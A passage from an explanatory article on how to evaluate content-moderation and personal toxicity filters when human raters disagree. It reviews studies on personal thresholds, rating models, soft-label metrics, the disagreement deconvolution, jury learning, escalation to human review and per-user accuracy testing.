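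However, the scoring made them look better in another way. Kumar and colleagues fitted each person's threshold and scored it on the same comments, often only 20 of them. A threshold can divide 20 comments in 21 ways, and the best of these will look good even if the person's answers follow no pattern. If someone answered by tossing a coin, the best threshold would still match about 66% of their answers on average, but only 50% of their answers to new comments. Real raters don't answer at random, and a threshold chosen for F1 will behave a little differently, but the published figures don't show how much of the 0.68 would remain on new comments. Tests of filters built by individual users therefore need to set aside some of each user's labels for scoring.

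Some of the personal thresholds did not really filter either. Anyone who wanted to hide nothing received a threshold of 1.0, which guarantees a near-perfect score. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which hides everything. Even with these advantages, more than a quarter of participants did no better than they had with the common threshold.

Tuning by demographic group achieved much less. The change in accuracy ranged from −2.7% to 20.6% depending on the trait, with age the most useful. Separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ participants and others did not change accuracy, despite the difference in odds. The comparison has the same weak baseline, but it suggests that a group's average judgement is a poor guide to an individual's.

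Personal thresholds probably help, and Gajewska and colleagues' later test of user profiles also suggests this. But the 86% figure is not a reliable estimate of the benefit users can expect, especially on an ordinary feed, where most comments are harmless and almost any threshold would classify them correctly.

### The end of Perspective

Researchers can repeat the experiment with the original tool, Perspective, only through December 31, 2026, when it will shut down, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it won't directly help users switch to another tool, and that it is closing Perspective because AI has evolved and there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool.

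Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that it had been an unstable measure for years. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. A user whose ideal threshold was 0.61 in 2020 might have needed a different one after the next update, even if their own views had stayed the same.

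Hartmann and colleagues also object to what the score was supposed to measure. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But the same comment drives some readers away and draws others in, so the definition treats a fact about readers as a property of the text. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so that researchers can keep studying the tool. Kumar and colleagues also published their ratings, which will outlast Perspective. Anyone can now test a modern model against the same people's answers, which would not be possible with majority labels alone.

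### Separating a strict rater from a severe comment

Suppose three of five raters flag one comment, and three of five different raters flag another. The comments have the same score, but if the first group flags nearly everything and the second group hardly anything, the second comment is probably worse. Unlike averaging, a rating model can account for this by estimating both how bad each comment is and how readily each rater flags comments.

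The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is built around such a model. Its raters answer ten questions about each comment, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) combines the answers with this equation:

log(pₖ ÷ pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater picks answer k on a question's scale, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they pick the answer one step below. The comment's hate speech score is θ, and the rater's severity is α. The question's difficulty is δ, which is higher when it takes a worse comment to get a "yes". The difficulty of moving up to answer k from the one below is τₖ.

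*Rating the Raters* (2026), a later paper that uses the corpus, explains that raters with higher "severity" are *less* likely to say that a comment has features of hate speech, because their threshold for hatefulness is higher. The term is confusing because these raters would ordinarily be called lenient.

For a single yes-or-no question with δ and τ set to zero, the log-odds of a "yes" are θ − α. A comment with a score of 1 (θ = 1) has an 88% chance of a "yes" from a strict rater (α = −1) and a 27% chance from a lenient one (α = 2). The software searches for the values that make the actual ratings most probable. If a rater says "yes" less often than other people who saw the same comments, the model raises that rater's α and does not change the comments' scores.

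A rating model needs raters who overlap across batches of comments. If five people rate one batch and nothing else, researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the comments were mild or the raters lenient. Kumar and colleagues had the same five people rate all 20 comments in a batch, so only raters who did the task more than once link one batch to another. Researchers who plan to use a rating model should deliberately vary which raters share a batch.

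A platform would mostly want θ, the comment's score with the raters' strictness removed. A personal filter would also need to account for the strictness of the person it serves, using that person's α. But the model gives each rater one α for all comments. It therefore assumes that all raters would rank the comments in the same order and differ only in how strict they are, so no value of α describes Family C in the earlier example.

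The model's quality checks could make matters worse. The researchers removed people who seemed to have given poor-quality labels, judging this partly by statistics on how well each rater fitted the model. Careless raters fit badly, but careful raters with unusual priorities may too, and those are the people a personal filter would help most.

### Disagreement inside one community

If neither a strictness score nor a demographic average captures what a person wants, raters from the community a comment is about might do better. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this with reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. These are words once used against a group that some of its members now use among themselves with pride or affection. They recruited 21 raters through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Between six and nine of them, all from a community that has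 reclaimed the word, labelled 100 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word.

The raters said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context it appeared. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if the writer belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the writer did not. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa but allows for missing answers. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The highest value for any single question was 0.33, for whether the b-word was derogatory.

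Differences in outlook only partly explain these very low figures. The raters had no training and saw each post without its thread or its author. Some uses of the f-word meant cigarettes, and at least one use of the b-word referred to a dog. Two people read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. More context would have settled some of these cases. Alpha, like kappa, can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, so raters may have often agreed about reporting the n-word when the writer is an outsider, despite the alpha of −0.06.

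Interviews with seven of the raters are better evidence that many of the differences were sincere. One trans rater did not use the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men. Others had grown up with different slurs in other languages, or had first encountered the b-word as an insult and only later as a joke among friends. All the raters came from networks of AI researchers, so they are unrepresentative, but people with such similar careers might be expected to agree more than a random sample would.

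Asking about the writer mattered most for the n-word. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for an identity attack with the share of raters who would report each post. On average, the two differed by 0.14 when raters assumed the writer was an outsider and by 0.42 when they assumed the writer was Black. The text was the same in both cases, so a dataset that stores one answer per rater and post would have lost this difference. Chance and colleagues still oppose having filters guess who the writer is, because that would amount to surveillance.

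### Users, AI and professional moderators

Having many people rate a few items reveals different things from having a few people rate many items. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) analysed a survey in which 863 registered users decided whether to keep or remove each of ten real comments from AOL's news pages. The comments covered violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Barnoy compared the users' 8,588 decisions with those already made by paid moderators and by the AI system of OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections.

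Users left the comments up 66% of the time. The AI favoured publishing seven of the ten comments, and the moderators approved five. Users' agreement was low with both the AI (kappa 0.189) and the moderators (kappa 0.086), but 523 users agreed more often with the AI, while 118 agreed more often with the moderators.

Users agreed with the AI more often than with the moderators, but the AI and the moderators reached the same decision on six of the ten comments, so the whole difference comes from the other four. On three of those, 78%, 67% and 58% of users sided with the AI, and on the fourth they split evenly. Four comments are too few to conclude that AI understands users better than professionals do. Barnoy's confidence interval for the difference in agreement is narrow, 9 to 11 percentage points, because there were many users. It doesn't account for how the result might change with ten other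 comments, and Barnoy treats the patterns by category as descriptive.

The "AI decision" also determined only whether a comment appeared before or after a moderator had checked it, which is a less serious choice than deleting it. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey, and the users who answered were unpaid volunteers.

The survey gives stronger evidence of how divided users are. Of 861 people, 50.5% would have left up one of the violent comments. If five raters labelled such a comment, the majority label would depend almost entirely on which five were chosen. Age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site explained no more than about 3% of the variation in whether a user sided with the AI or the moderators.

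The users' reasons show that people can agree on whether a comment is toxic and still disagree about what to do with it. In 38% of decisions to leave a comment up, the user explained that it was not toxic, and in another 35%, that it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. Recording only the decision would hide the difference between these two groups, and recording only toxicity would put many of the second group with those who wanted the comment removed.

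### Is all disagreement a matter of perspective?

Raters don't always disagree this much. A 2024 study of Reddit conversations found high agreement across labelling methods. This is weaker evidence than agreement between people, since two methods that each pool several raters can give matching results even when the raters within each disagree. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every dataset hides many minority judgements. Raters in Kumar and colleagues' pilot also mostly agreed about the comments at either end of Perspective's scale. For items like these, collecting several labels each may waste money.

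A more serious objection is that some apparent differences in perspective are just careless answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, which generally favours keeping raters' separate answers, accepts that researchers will make little use of them unless they can also keep out spam and inattention. The paper recommends checks that do not compare raters with each other, such as qualification rounds, completion times, and control items on which no reasonable person could disagree. Researchers can also show raters the same item twice and use the results to correct a filter's score for raters' inconsistency. Kumar and colleagues relied mainly on a question about which word the survey had used and an open question about what "toxic" means. Those questions would catch a bot or someone who had not read anything, but not someone who stopped paying attention partway through.

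Demographic explanations are open to a similar objection, since researchers who collect raters' age, gender and race may treat these as the reason for disagreement simply because they have the data. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites work in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did not predict hate speech ratings effectively. In another study, social media use and opinions on whether toxic content is a problem predicted them much better. It makes sense to ask raters about things that are relevant to the task. For a video filter, asking whether a child has recently been in hospital might be more useful than asking for the family's income and postcode. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* still defends recruiting people from different backgrounds, because they ought to be heard even if they often turn out to agree. That seems right, but more detailed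 questions also intrude further on people's privacy, and minority groups can end up doing a lot of unpleasant rating for little benefit.

A rater's answer can be sincere and still wrong. The paper's example is a painting of a bird, which someone might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits of what is reasonable are much harder to draw for hate speech or harm to children, and many datasets don't state them. If a rater sincerely believes that a death threat is harmless, researchers can keep the label, discard it, or keep it but forbid filters to act on it. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but anyone using the dataset needs to know which one the researchers made. Someone still has to decide when a personalised filter should follow its user's judgement, because a filter that shows people only the misinformation they already believe would score very well against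 their own labels.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* repeats Plank's observation that most papers in this tradition still test their models against a single merged label. A model might learn from five separate opinions per comment and then be marked wrong whenever it departs from the most common one. Researchers could instead compare the model's predictions with the full distribution of answers, or score it separately against each rater.

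## Accuracy scores that take disagreement into account

Evaluators who keep every rater's answer still need to turn those answers into a score. One option is to use a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If two of six raters call a tweet hateful, its soft label is 33% hateful and 67% not hateful, while its majority label is "not hateful". Many AI models give each possible answer a probability, which evaluators can compare with the share of raters who chose that answer.

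### Matching the spread of opinion

Cross-entropy was long the usual way to make this comparison. For a filter with two possible answers, it is:

cross-entropy = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of raters who would hide the item and q is the model's probability of "hide". Lower scores are better, and the score for any item is lowest when the model's probability matches the raters' share (q = p). The score rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that some raters chose.

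A perfect prediction scores zero only when the raters are unanimous. If 30% of raters would hide a video, a model that predicts exactly 30% scores 0.61. If all raters would hide the video and the model predicts 60%, it scores 0.51. This lower score looks better, although the prediction is much worse.

Average scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets. In 2023, the Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi) used cross-entropy to rank systems on four collections of offensive or abusive text. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reports a best score of 0.185 for conversations with chatbots and 0.472 for one set of tweets. But raters had all agreed on 86% of the conversations and only 42% of the tweets. Judging by how the votes on those tweets were split, even perfect predictions would have scored about 0.34.

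*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and is zero for any perfect prediction. For answers on a scale, it used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far off a prediction is on the scale.

None of these measures accounts for who gave which answer. Another of the 2023 datasets contains tweets about Brexit and immigration, judged by three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim raters labelled the tweet hateful and the others did not. The soft label for such a tweet is 50% hateful, which hides this pattern. The majority label hides it too, because the organisers broke ties at random.

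A good soft label also doesn't determine what a filter should do. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, point out that a platform must eventually remove a comment or leave it up. If a model correctly predicts that 30% of people would hide a video, and the platform shows it to everyone, the model gets a perfect score even though 30% of people get the wrong result. A personal filter can make different decisions for different people, but the soft label doesn't identify the 30% who would hide the video.

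### The disagreement deconvolution

An evaluator could instead compare each decision with every rater's label and count the matches. But raters' mistakes would then lower the filter's score, as would their differences of opinion. To try to remove the effect of mistakes, Gordon and colleagues score a filter against each rater's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

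Their method starts with test-retest disagreement, r, the share of repeated questions on which raters change their answer. Suppose raters depart from their usual answer with probability f, the flip rate. With two possible answers, a rater contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers is a departure, so r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

The flip rate then corrects the observed share of raters who chose an answer, p:

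p* = (p − f) ÷ (1 − 2f)

The result, p*, estimates the share of raters for whom this is the usual answer. Negative values count as zero. With K possible answers instead of two, f ÷ (K − 1) replaces f in the numerator and K × f ÷ (K − 1) replaces 2f in the denominator.

Suppose raters change their answer on 18% of repeated questions. The flip rate is then (1 − √(1 − 0.36)) ÷ 2, or 0.10. If 30% of raters called a video inappropriate, the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 25%. As a check, if 25% of raters usually object and everyone flips 10% of the time, 22.5% object as usual and 7.5% object by mistake, which makes 30%.

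To score a filter, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels per item at random from the corrected shares. They then calculate accuracy, recall or another standard measure against this new test set, where the same video can be labeled appropriate in some rows and inappropriate in others. If a filter shows the video, its decision is right for 75% of raters and wrong for 25%.

No filter that gives everyone the same label can score above 75% on this video, because only 75% of people agree with the majority label. Gordon and colleagues use the term "oracle" for an imaginary filter that always predicts the majority label, and they use its score to estimate the best that any shared filter could achieve. A personal filter can exceed that score, and personalisation could add at most the difference between the oracle's score and 100%. In the earlier example of three families, that difference was 33 percentage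 points.

The paper's worked example does not quite follow its own formula. For a comment that 60% of raters called toxic, with a flip rate of 0.176, Gordon and colleagues report 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% to discard. The formula gives 65% toxic and 35% not toxic. The ratio of toxic to not toxic is nearly the same, so the mistake is minor, but discarding labels would give contested comments slightly less weight in the final score.

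### Results for toxicity and other tasks

The main test used Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments, most of them judged by between four and ten people. The dataset includes 100,696 repeated judgements, but few people saw the same comment more than twice. Gordon and colleagues therefore sorted the comments into 20 bands by how divided the raters were and estimated one flip rate for each band, with an average of 12.2%.

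Against majority labels, an oracle is perfect by definition. Against individual raters, its scores were:

| Task | Measure | All labels as given | After removing slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of climate articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
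| Meanings of ambiguous words | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Disagreement matters much less for objects and word meanings than for toxicity and credibility, although a nine-point loss on photographs is not trivial.

Gordon and colleagues summarise the toxicity result as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but 0.95 is the best published model's score against majority labels, while 0.73 is the oracle's score against individual raters. A real model they tested both ways dropped from 0.973 to 0.726, so the size of the correction is about right. That model is now old, but a newer one would be scored against the same divided raters.

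A filter could still beat the oracle's ROC AUC of 0.73. The oracle only labels comments "toxic" or "not toxic", so it treats a comment that 40% of people find toxic the same as one that nobody does. Ranking the first comment above the second would raise the ROC AUC. A filter can also reach 100% recall by hiding everything. Following the majority gives a shared filter the best possible score only on accuracy.

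The oracle's recall was 0.49, so about half of individual objections were to comments that most raters accepted. A shared filter could follow the majority perfectly and still show people about half of what they object to. After the correction, the real model's recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while its precision barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.51. Scoring this model against majority labels had therefore mainly underestimated how often it failed to block comments that people objected to.

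### How far to trust the correction

The correction is sensitive to the flip rate. At the 25% inconsistency rate that Xu and Jurgens cite, the observed 30% in the example above becomes 22% instead of 25%. At a 42% inconsistency rate, it becomes zero. Raters who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, so retesting them too soon makes them look more consistent than they are, and the correction then leaves some of their slips in the data.

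The formula also assumes that slips are random and equally likely for everyone in a band. Suppose a tenth of parents always want to hide hospital videos and nobody answers by mistake. If those videos share a band with more confusing ones and are assigned a flip rate of 10%, the formula reduces the estimated share of parents who object to zero. Gordon and colleagues accept that the correction can go too far, but consider this unlikely when many people have rated an item. The risk is serious when an item has only five raters.

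Many datasets contain no repeated questions. For these, Gordon and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique from film recommendation that predicts each rater's answers from patterns in everybody's answers. They treat its error rate as the flip rate. On the toxic comments, this gives a flip rate of 16.3% instead of 12.2% and raises the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.81. On the adult web pages, the flip rate is 22.6% instead of 5.4%. As they acknowledge, SVD is bad at predicting the answers of people with stable but unusual opinions, so it will count some of those opinions as noise. It is probably worth repeating even a few questions.

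The number of raters per item also affects the oracle's score. If the public is evenly split on a comment, no shared decision can suit more than 50% of people. But among five randomly chosen raters, the larger side averages 69%, so an oracle that follows their majority looks 69% accurate. Removing slips raises the figure further. Gordon and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from a pilot of about a thousand items, which seems reasonable as long as each item has enough raters.

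They checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, treating each person's most frequent answer as their usual one. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's uncorrected accuracy and its accuracy based on usual answers, and 36% of the same gap in ROC AUC.

Even perfect removal of slips would not help if the raters differ from the filter's users.

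### Choosing whose opinions count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the developer to state whose opinions count. Its model, trained on the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, predicts how each individual rater would score a new comment. It uses the comment's text, the rater's earlier answers and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six parents and six people without children. The software draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

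The choice of jurors can decide the outcome. Suppose 20% of parents in general would hide a video tour of a children's hospital, but 70% of parents whose child has just had an operation would. A jury with nine general parents and three from the second group would cast an average of 3.9 of its 12 votes to hide the video. With three general parents and nine from the second group, the average would be 6.9. A majority label also comes from a particular mix of people, but usually nobody chose that mix deliberately.

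On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings of new comments were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everybody. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. For Black raters, the racial group whose ratings the standard model predicted least accurately, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. All the raters had ratings in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would predict a new user's ratings.

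Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and 16 of them produced usable ones. On average, the share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share in the original dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's decisions on 13.6% of comments, and raters disagreed more about those comments than about the rest.

More diverse juries may not explain all of the 13.6% of decisions that changed, because the comparison also changed the model. In Gordon and colleagues' test on groups of ten actual raters, their model's predictions of the average rating were off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model, so some decisions may have changed because the new model was more accurate. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original dataset would have separated the two effects.

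The jurors' labels are also only predictions, because nobody asks the real people about the new comment. An evaluator can avoid this problem by collecting real labels and weighting them by a stated mix of raters. The score would still describe a group, though, and the right jury for one family may be a single person.

### Predicting individual raters

The 2025 edition of LeWiDi tested how well teams' methods could predict both the soft label for each item and the label each rater gave it. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None was about content moderation, but irony is subjective in a similar way and often makes comments hard to moderate.

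For irony, 506 raters had provided 94,342 labels, an average of 186 each. The best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong. Always predicting the most frequent label gave an error rate of 31.6%, and only the winning team did significantly better than this baseline. It was somewhat easier to improve on a fixed guess when predicting soft labels, which here are the share of raters who saw irony. The winner's predictions were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the fixed guess.

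Some of the other results were much better. On the paraphrase dataset, where raters used a scale from −5 to 5, the best system's predictions of individual answers were off by about 0.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the fixed guess. But the same four people rated every item, and the leading systems used their written explanations of their answers. Few users will do that much work for a filter, and no user can explain their reaction to a video they haven't seen yet.

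The three best systems overall predicted each rater's answer and then combined the answers into a soft label. One of them, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of how a rater had labelled other items. The overall winner also relied on raters' past answers, which helped considerably, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. A team with a smaller model did get better results by including raters' nationality and ethnicity, so such details may still help when a system can't make good use of past answers.

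Leonardelli and colleagues note that every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data. The results therefore provide little evidence about new users, which is an important gap because everyone who uses a personal filter is a new user at first.

### Sending contested items to people

A filter could refer doubtful items to a person instead of guessing. Conformal prediction is a general method for deciding which items are doubtful. The developer sets aside some items with known answers and records the probability the model gave to each correct answer. The developer then chooses a cut-off that would have kept the correct answer about 90% of the time. For a new item, the filter keeps every answer that passes the cut-off. If only "show" passes, the filter shows the item. If both "show" and "hide" pass, it can refer the item to a person.

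The 90% guarantee holds on average when new items resemble the ones set aside, and it applies to the answers the developer treated as correct. A filter calibrated on majority labels would include the majority's answer 90% of the time, but that doesn't guarantee the same rate for the answers of a user who often disagrees with the majority.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, examined whether conformal scores reflect human disagreement, but did not test the guarantee itself. They ran four small open models from 2024 on four moderation datasets. The models were generally less certain when raters disagreed more, though the link was weak in some datasets. Sometimes a model chose an answer that none of the raters had chosen, which the paper calls a "ghost prediction". The larger models were more confident in these predictions than the smaller ones, so confidence alone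 is a risky reason to skip human review. But some ghost predictions may be reasonable minority answers, because three of the datasets had only about six raters per item.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) used disagreement between AI agents to flag comments that people may disagree about. Five copies of one language model were given different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 comments and explained why. Wawer and Chudziak expected people to disagree most when the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. The 127 comments that fit this pattern did have the highest average disagreement among human raters.

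A score based on both the agents' decisions and their reasons had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, so it accounted for about 17% of the variation. Its ROC AUC for finding the most contested quarter of comments was 0.72, a modest improvement on 0.66 for the agents' votes alone and 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence. Wawer and Chudziak considered automation safest when the agents made the same decision for similar reasons, but human disagreement was fairly high for those comments too, though there were only 41 of them. No score could predict disagreement perfectly with so few raters per comment.

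Finding contested items is also different from finding expensive mistakes. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, assumes that leaving up a toxic comment costs five times as much as removing a harmless one, and that asking a person costs half as much as a wrongful removal. If p is the share of raters who call the comment toxic, the expected cost is 5 × p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it:

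| Raters who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Ask a person | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or ask |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Remove |

Asking helps most at about 17%, where leaving the comment up and removing it are equally bad. It doesn't help at all at 50%, where people disagree most.

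Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from the collection behind the Jigsaw dataset. The model's confidence was slightly worse than guessing at identifying contested comments, with a ROC AUC of 0.46. The score rose to 0.75 when Yadav asked the model six narrower questions, on topics such as threats and insults, and measured how undecided the answers were. The same technique scored 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from another source, barely better than guessing. Perspective's confidence scored 0.75 on a smaller sample of the original comments, but Perspective had been trained on them.

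The ranking was reversed for reducing costs. Sending people the comments the model was least confident about achieved about a third of the possible savings over a random choice, while the six-question technique achieved almost none. This was partly luck, because the model overestimated toxicity. When it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters had objected, which happens to be close to the point where asking saves the most. Yadav sensibly recommends correcting the probabilities and then calculating the expected costs directly.

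Neither Yadav nor Wawer and Chudziak tested their methods with the people who would have to answer. Yadav's calculation treats a moderator's decision as final, but on a contested comment that decision will still disappoint many users. For a personal filter, the user is the obvious person to ask. A mother can decide whether her son should see the hospital tour, but she will probably turn the filter off if it asks her fifty times a day.

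## Tests against each user's own labels

An evaluator can test a personal filter against its user's own judgments. The user labels a set of items "show" or "hide". The evaluator uses some of these items to set up the filter, then counts how often the finished filter makes the same decision as the user on the rest. Only her labels determine the score, so if she hides hospital videos, a filter that hides them is right.

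Kumar and colleagues scored their personal thresholds without holding back any items for testing, which made the results look better than they were. The main test by Gajewska and colleagues may have the same weakness. They scored filters for 100 people on 1,702 labels, about 17 per person. Each person had provided only 10 to 25 labels in total, so the test seems to include most of the labels that had shaped the profiles.

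In a separate experiment, the researchers did hold labels back, building each profile from a person's first 2 to 22 labels and testing it on the rest. The personal filters beat the universal filter after only two labels. But two labels can't reveal much about a person, so part of this early lead probably comes from the universal filter being weak. With 22 labels in the profile, even someone with 25 had only three left for testing.

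### Averages and the worst-served users

Per-user accuracy is simple to calculate:

per-user accuracy = held-back items on which filter and user agree ÷ all of that user's held-back items

Averaging the users' individual scores gives each person equal weight, while pooling all the labels before scoring gives more weight to people who labelled more. Gajewska and colleagues published pooled scores, so a person with 25 labels could count two and a half times as much as a person with 10.

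Either figure can hide people for whom the filter fails. Suppose an evaluator tests two filters with 100 users:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for 90 of the users | 90% | 84% |
| Accuracy for the other 10 | 40% | 84% |
| Average per-user accuracy | 85% | 84% |
| Average for the worst-served tenth | 40% | 84% |

Anyone who chooses by the average will pick Filter 1, which does worse than a coin toss for ten people. Reporting the average for the lowest-scoring tenth as well would reveal this problem without extra testing.

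Each user's score also needs its own baseline. An accuracy of 88% would be poor for someone who wants to hide only 10% of items, but good for someone who wants to hide half.

### Labels, rules and prompts

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, used this design to compare ways of setting up a filter. They recruited 37 students with no programming experience and asked them to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. The comments came from real gun control videos by The Young Turks, a left-leaning news show.

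Each student first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove", and these labels were the test set. On average, students wanted to remove 35 of the 100. They disagreed a good deal, and on half of the comments at most 75% of them chose the same label.

The students then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each. In one system they labelled more comments, and a simple statistical model learned from the labels. The software kept choosing the comments whose predicted labels were least certain, a technique called active learning. In the second system they wrote keyword rules, such as removing any comment that contains both an insult and the name of a political party. In the third they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 applied the description. Every 30 seconds, Wang and colleagues scored each filter against its maker's 100 labels.

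The final differences between the methods, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with labels | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Prompts compared with rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Rules compared with labels | −0.4 | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompting had statistically significant advantages in recall and F1, and rules were significantly more precise than labels. Prompting reached 95% of its best F1 within about five minutes but improved little after that.

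Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting performed best, and by F1 it did, but they give too little attention to its accuracy, which was the same as that of the rules. For a student who wanted 35 comments removed, the prompts' 23-point advantage in recall means they caught about eight more of those comments than the rules did. If accuracy stayed the same, the prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the student wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. One student worried about ending up in an echo chamber and preferred to see some unpleasant comments, while another didn't mind losing a few harmless ones because there would always be more.

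This helps to explain why the students had no clear favourite when they ranked the methods for real use, though other reasons had little to do with scores. Students found labelling easiest when they had only a vague sense of what they disliked, and they rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating. Rules suited narrow wishes, such as avoiding all news of a particular bombing, and made the filter's decisions easy to understand. Prompts suited broad but clear wishes. Students who used them read only 53 comments on average while building a filter, compared with 133 for labelling and 127 for rules, and reading fewer comments matters to people who want a filter because the comments upset them. But the prompted filters also made baffling mistakes. One removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and another let through a comment that its maker had pasted into the prompt as an example of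 what to remove.

Each method in the comparison used a different kind of model, so the labelling system's low recall may be due more to its simple model than to the use of labels. GPT-4 might have done well with the same labels, and today's models would probably do better still. The students also spent three minutes inspecting each finished filter's decisions on the test comments before building the next one. Using what they learned there could have inflated the later scores. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of order, and the random order should at least have kept the comparison between methods fair.

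*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, combined labels and prompts. For each of 16 students, software drafted a filter from a short description and 20 labels, and the student then revised it by choosing which mistakes to fix. For comparison, an automatic method revised the same draft without the student's help. On 100 held-back comments per student, the interactive filters were 63.8% accurate and the automatic ones 63.0%. All 16 students preferred the interactive method, largely for the control it gave them. They also believed it had improved their filters more. The test does not support this belief, but 100 comments per person may be too few to detect improvements in the cases they cared about.

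### How many test labels does each user need?

A user's held-back items are a sample of everything the filter will ever have to judge, so the measured accuracy will differ somewhat from the true one. If the items are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

Here a is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test items. With 20 items and an accuracy of 80%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 17 percentage points either way. The filter could be excellent, or it could be wrong more than a third of the time. More labels help slowly:

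| Test items per user | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±17 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

Halving the margin for one user takes four times as many labels from that user. Adding users makes the average more precise but doesn't narrow the margin for any one of them. With 37 users and 100 labels each, chance in the choice of items moves the average by only about 1.3 points either way. The remaining uncertainty in the average comes mainly from which 37 people took part. A study can therefore show that one method is better on average without having enough labels to show whether a particular participant's filter works.

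Small tests also exaggerate the differences between users. Suppose 100 people all have filters that are truly 80% accurate, and each person tests theirs on 20 items. By chance alone, the ten lowest scores will average about 63%. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the filter fails a minority of users. To check, the evaluator can retest those ten filters on new items. If the low scores were bad luck, the new ones will average about 80%.

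Users' inconsistency lowers the scores further. Xu and Jurgens cite a 25% rate of changed answers, and at that rate even a filter that always gave the user's usual answer would score only about 85%.

### Can demographics replace a user's labels?

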